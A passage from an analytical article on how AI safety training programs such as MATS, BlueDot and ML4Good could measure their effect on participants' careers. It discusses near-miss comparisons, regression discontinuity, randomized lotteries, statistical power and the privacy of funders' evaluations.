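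Helping people start earlier can be worth a lot. BlueDot says it helped the other 85 people from its 2022 course find good roles sooner, but doesn't say by how much. If it saved each of them six months, they gained 42.5 years of work in total, at a cost of about £3,500 per year of work, even if the course brought in nobody new. Over a 30-year career, starting one year earlier adds little compared with bringing in someone who would never have joined, but it adds a quarter as much if only the next four years matter. Displacement applies here too, because an alumnus who starts a job a year early may be taking it from someone who could have done it that year.

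Programs also help employers choose whom to hire. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. During a fellowship, a mentor can observe someone for months. So even if a fellow would have become an equally good researcher elsewhere, the program may have spared the employer a long search or a bad hire.

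If screening is the main benefit, though, a fellowship may be an expensive way to get it. Some interviewees proposed four-week work trials, which could test four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was often too short to tell who could work without close supervision.

New organizations differ from ordinary placements because they create jobs. If Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, then MATS's effect includes the jobs at Apollo and whatever its staff have achieved beyond what they would have done elsewhere. But a new organization needs money and senior researchers, and may take both from existing ones. Training mentors is also valuable because supervisors are scarce. According to Kidd, several MATS mentors say that the program helped them learn to lead research. If each of them can now supervise two more juniors well,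 that may do more for the field than placing two more fellows in jobs that already have plenty of good candidates.

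## Could programs measure their effect better, and should they?

AI safety programs already have most of what they need to estimate their effect better, because they keep records on rejected applicants. In a 2026 audit, Thomas-Walters looked for signs that any of 17 programs had used such records. She used AI to find and extract what the programs had published, then checked every figure against the live page. None had published a comparison group, meaning similar people who didn't take part and whose careers are used to estimate what would have happened without the program. None had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, two published caveats beside their main figure, and one gave its full cost per outcome.

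The audit covers only public material, so a program with good private data gets the same mark as one with none. But no program had published its outcome measures in advance, and that still matters because staff who already know that a cohort wrote many papers and found few jobs can choose to report only the papers.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the programs with the most money tended to publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp has a small budget but commissioned an outside assessment, while BlueDot has raised $35 million and doesn't explain how it got its 25% placement rate. Kidd replied that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had little incentive to do the same. He is probably right, but that means funders have been giving money without requiring public evidence. Kidd also pointed out that MATS, the richest of these programs, tries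 to share a lot of data, and Thomas-Walters agrees that it is among the most transparent.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just above a program's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The program would take scores from a past admissions round and choose an outcome to measure. She suggests full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision, with publication as a second measure. Someone would then look up both groups on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without surveying anyone. By December 2026, such a study could include anyone who got a decision before mid-2025.

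Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Eighteen months later, 60% of those who scored 70 to 74 work in AI safety, compared with 45% of those who scored 65 to 69. The program may not account for the whole gap of 15 percentage points, because the admitted group also scored about five points higher on average, and stronger applicants tend to do better with or without the program. Regression discontinuity corrects for this. The analyst plots outcomes against scores on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump at the cutoff. If the share working in AI safety rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, five of the 15 percentage points come from the difference in scores and ten come from the program.

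This comparison works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. Staff must not have raised a favorite's score from 69 to 70, and whoever looks up applicants' careers must search equally hard for both groups. Near-miss applicants may also have joined another program. If half of the people MATS rejected went to LASR Labs, the study would partly compare the two programs.

The people just above and below the cutoff must also be about equally promising. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again in retrospect. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". This is only one person's judgment, but it suggests a small difference in score means very little.

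A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, had more faith in the ratings. He couldn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted who went on to perform in the top tenth. But the lowest tenth of a 20-person camp is two people, and even if the ratings were worthless, either of them would reach the top tenth in only about one camp in five.

Another commenter, who manages technical hiring, warned that interviewers can use the same label for different qualities and that its meaning can drift between rounds. Programs could check this by comparing the scores two assessors gave the same application. If the scale has drifted, a 70 from one year isn't equivalent to a 70 from another, and programs would be safer counting how many places each person was from the cutoff in their own round.

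Consent is also a problem, because applicants gave their information to get into a program and may not expect staff to study their careers. Thomas-Walters says programs need either new consent or a documented assessment that their interest in the research justifies using the data. They should also replace names with codes and publish nothing about individuals. People with disappointing careers may be less willing to give new consent, which could bring back the main weakness of surveys. For future rounds, she recommends adding a consent checkbox to the application form.

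### Dutch scientists who just missed a grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this design to study early-career grants in the Netherlands. The Dutch research council gives €250,000 to recent PhDs whose proposals score above a strict threshold. Bol and colleagues compared winners in the two ranks just above the threshold with applicants in the two ranks just below.

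The narrow winners were more likely to win a midcareer grant later (26% versus 10% of those who narrowly missed). After eight years, they had received about €180,000 more in research funding on average, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28% versus 19%). Applicants at other neighboring ranks didn't differ significantly in later funding, which is good evidence that the grant itself caused the funding gap.

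But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold, so the grant advanced people's careers without measurably improving their research. If employers trusted a fellowship's name, its placement rate could likewise rise even if it taught people nothing. This is a good reason to look at fellows' research as well as their jobs.

The losers were also less likely to apply for a midcareer grant. Only 40% did, compared with 59% of the winners, and this wasn't because they had left academia or the country. If the winners had applied at the lower rate, with the same success rate, about 18% of them would have won a midcareer grant instead of 26%. On that assumption, the difference in application rates explains about half of the gap.

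An AI safety study that compares accepted applicants with near-miss applicants would have to allow for the possibility that rejection discourages people. If it does, near-miss applicants do worse than they would have if the program had never existed, and the comparison makes the program look better than it is. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost programs almost nothing.

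### Future Academy's rejected applicants

A small program outside AI safety has already followed up with people it rejected. Future Academy, a free six-month program that ended in April 2023, was mostly for students new to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, staff surveyed the top 30 rejected applicants who weren't already heavily involved in the movement, offering each a $20 gift card, and 14 replied. At $20 each, the gift cards cost $280, while the whole program cost $229,726.

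In the survey, 92% of fellows said they had changed their career plans in ways that would make their careers more impactful, but 71% of rejected applicants said the same. The program therefore accounts for at most about 21 of those 92 percentage points, much less than the fellows' answers alone would suggest.

Staff also scored each person's career prospects as 0, 1, 2 or 10, and reported that the rejected applicants' total was about 40% lower than the fellows'. Comparing totals overstates the gap, because the fellows' total covers 25 people and Impact Academy scaled the rejected applicants' total to 21 people. Per person, the fellows averaged 3.2 and the rejected applicants 2.2, which is 30% lower. Two people accounted for about two-thirds of the rejected group's points, and two more with scores that high would have put that group ahead.

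Even the smaller gap may come from selection. Staff compared the rejected applicants with all the fellows, including the strongest, and didn't score the rejected applicants' starting point. They also knew who had been in the program when they gave scores. Impact Academy acknowledges that it was biased and that the comparison should have been more rigorous. A program can get a comparison group this way with little effort, but the result is weak evidence of whether Future Academy worked.

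### How many people would a study need?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is approximately

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share of people who would get the outcome anyway and *n* is the number in each group. The 2.8 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. If half would get safety jobs anyway and each group has 60 people, the formula gives 2.8 × √(0.5/60), or about 26 percentage points.

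| People in each group | Smallest detectable gap | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points | One ML4Good camp |
| 60 | 26 points | A MATS cohort, by Thomas-Walters's count |
| 120 | 18 points | Offers from MATS for summer 2026 |
| 600 | 8 points | Nearly all MATS alumni by August 2026 |

These effects are large for a program. BlueDot estimated that its 2022 course brought in 20 of 342 people, an effect of about 6 percentage points. Detecting an effect that size would take about 1,000 people in each group, but BlueDot rejected only 108 applicants that year.

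Regression discontinuity needs still more people, because the score alone determines who is admitted and the analyst has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score. If this triples the number required, groups of 120 can detect only a gap of about 31 points. To get 120 admitted applicants near the cutoff, a program would also have to admit more than 120, because many score well above it.

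Thomas-Walters wants programs to pool their data. That would make an average effect easier to detect, but it wouldn't show which programs produced it. If pooling isn't possible, she would settle for a simple comparison of admitted applicants with those who were narrowly rejected.

A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a small study would find nothing and lead people to conclude that the program doesn't work. That conclusion would be a mistake. If a study with 120 people in each group found a gap of 5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +18, so the program might be useless or extremely good. Another commenter replied that weak evidence can still improve a decision if people treat it as weak. That is true, but programs should calculate how precise a study's result is likely to be before they begin it.

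It might also help to measure the time until someone's first safety job, as Thomas-Walters suggests. This would suit MATS's aim of speeding people up. If most near-miss applicants also find safety jobs, but a year later than participants, a count taken after three years would not show the effect.

### Would a study look at the right people?

The commenter who had worked with ML4Good said its camps are run mainly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff, such as the fifteenth-best and sixteenth-best, would never include those three, because nobody similar to them is rejected.

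Thomas-Walters answered that the best people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the program may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. This is plausible, but a small effect on an exceptional person can still be worth a lot. If one researcher will achieve as much as 20 ordinary ones, raising their chance of entering the field by five percentage points is worth as much as adding one ordinary researcher for certain. Thomas-Walters accepts that her design can help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but is less suited to deciding whether the program should exist.

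The same commenter objected that some programs don't have an arbitrary cutoff. A camp might get 100 applications, find that 15 meet its standard, and run with 15 people despite having room for 25. But regression discontinuity needs a cutoff that staff follow consistently, whatever their reason for choosing it. A fixed standard may even be easier to study than one that changes with the number of places.

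MATS is a harder case because its mentors make the final choice of fellows. Two mentors may disagree about the same applicant, so there may be no single score that decides who gets in. If each mentor ranks applicants, an analyst could count how many places above or below that mentor's cutoff each applicant fell. If mentors choose fellows after interviews without ranking applicants, MATS would have to use the plain comparison.

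Kidd's main objection was that AI as capable as people is probably only a few years away and every cohort counts, so giving the best mentors slightly worse fellows could do great harm. Mentors are volunteers, and the top ones want to work only with the best fellows. He also objected to the long wait for results. These are reasonable objections to an experiment on future cohorts, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out. The results already exist, and no mentor would have to take a different fellow.

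Another commenter thought programs should just assume they work and spend the money on improvements. But a fellowship uses money and mentors' time that could go to other safety work, so it can be a poor choice even if every fellow benefits. Program staff also need to know which parts help. A comparison might show that a program gets people jobs sooner but not better jobs.

### Lotteries and questions for employers

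A randomized trial would give a clearer answer, because the people admitted and those turned away would differ only by chance at the start. A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS try this for one round, choosing at random among its best applicants. He thought the applicants might need to be followed for three to five years.

Education charities do run such trials. Malengo helps Ugandan high school graduates study for a bachelor's degree in Germany. Four years after the program began, Haushofer and Nerland reported early results from a randomized trial of it.

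Several people thought it unfair that the best applicant might lose a place by chance. One person replied that the ranking among good applicants is mostly noise, and that a program could explain the lottery in advance and give those who lost a certificate saying they had qualified. A program could also admit its clear favorites and use a lottery only for the last places. But if MATS offered 40 of its places by lottery to 80 borderline applicants, one round could detect only a gap of about 31 points or more between those admitted and those turned away. MATS would have to persuade mentors to accept several such lotteries before it learned much.

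Large online courses are better suited to randomization than fellowships, which depend on a few volunteer mentors who insist on choosing their own fellows. BlueDot could reach 1,000 people in each group of a trial much sooner than a fellowship could.

None of these studies would measure displacement, since they follow applicants and not the jobs they take. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied, though managers may exaggerate how much better their choice was. The survey could be as short as one question, and managers could also estimate how much time the program saved them in finding the person. She would add data on how long jobs stay vacant and how often employers readvertise them, to see whether the field is short of people.

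### Evaluations that funders keep private

Better evidence may already exist. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has never released them. Outsiders can't tell whether these used a comparison group or relied on alumni surveys like those MATS publishes.

Kidd argued that such evaluations might be better than independent ones, because judging a safety program requires understanding the research in detail, and the funder employs many of the people who do. A critic replied that choosing among available grants, which is a grantmaker's job, is different from measuring what a program caused. Kidd then agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better. He said he would fund an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, if MATS didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

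Expertise in AI safety is essential for judging whether a fellow's research is useful, and people still disagree about those judgments. In the meantime, an outside evaluator could find out whether rejected applicants now have safety jobs, which requires much less expertise. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes. It could also ask the programs it funds to submit their scores and results in the same format, which would make pooling the data much easier.

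The audit led ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for alumni who didn't answer, caveats and a full cost per outcome. Staff chose the outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before running the camps.

ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. It should be able to find near-miss applicants easily, since its camps turn away most people who apply, but it will need to combine several camps to get a large enough sample. It scheduled four in Europe for September and October 2026. Even if it followed all of the roughly 80 participants and 80 near-miss applicants, it could reliably detect only a gap between the groups of about 22 percentage points or larger.
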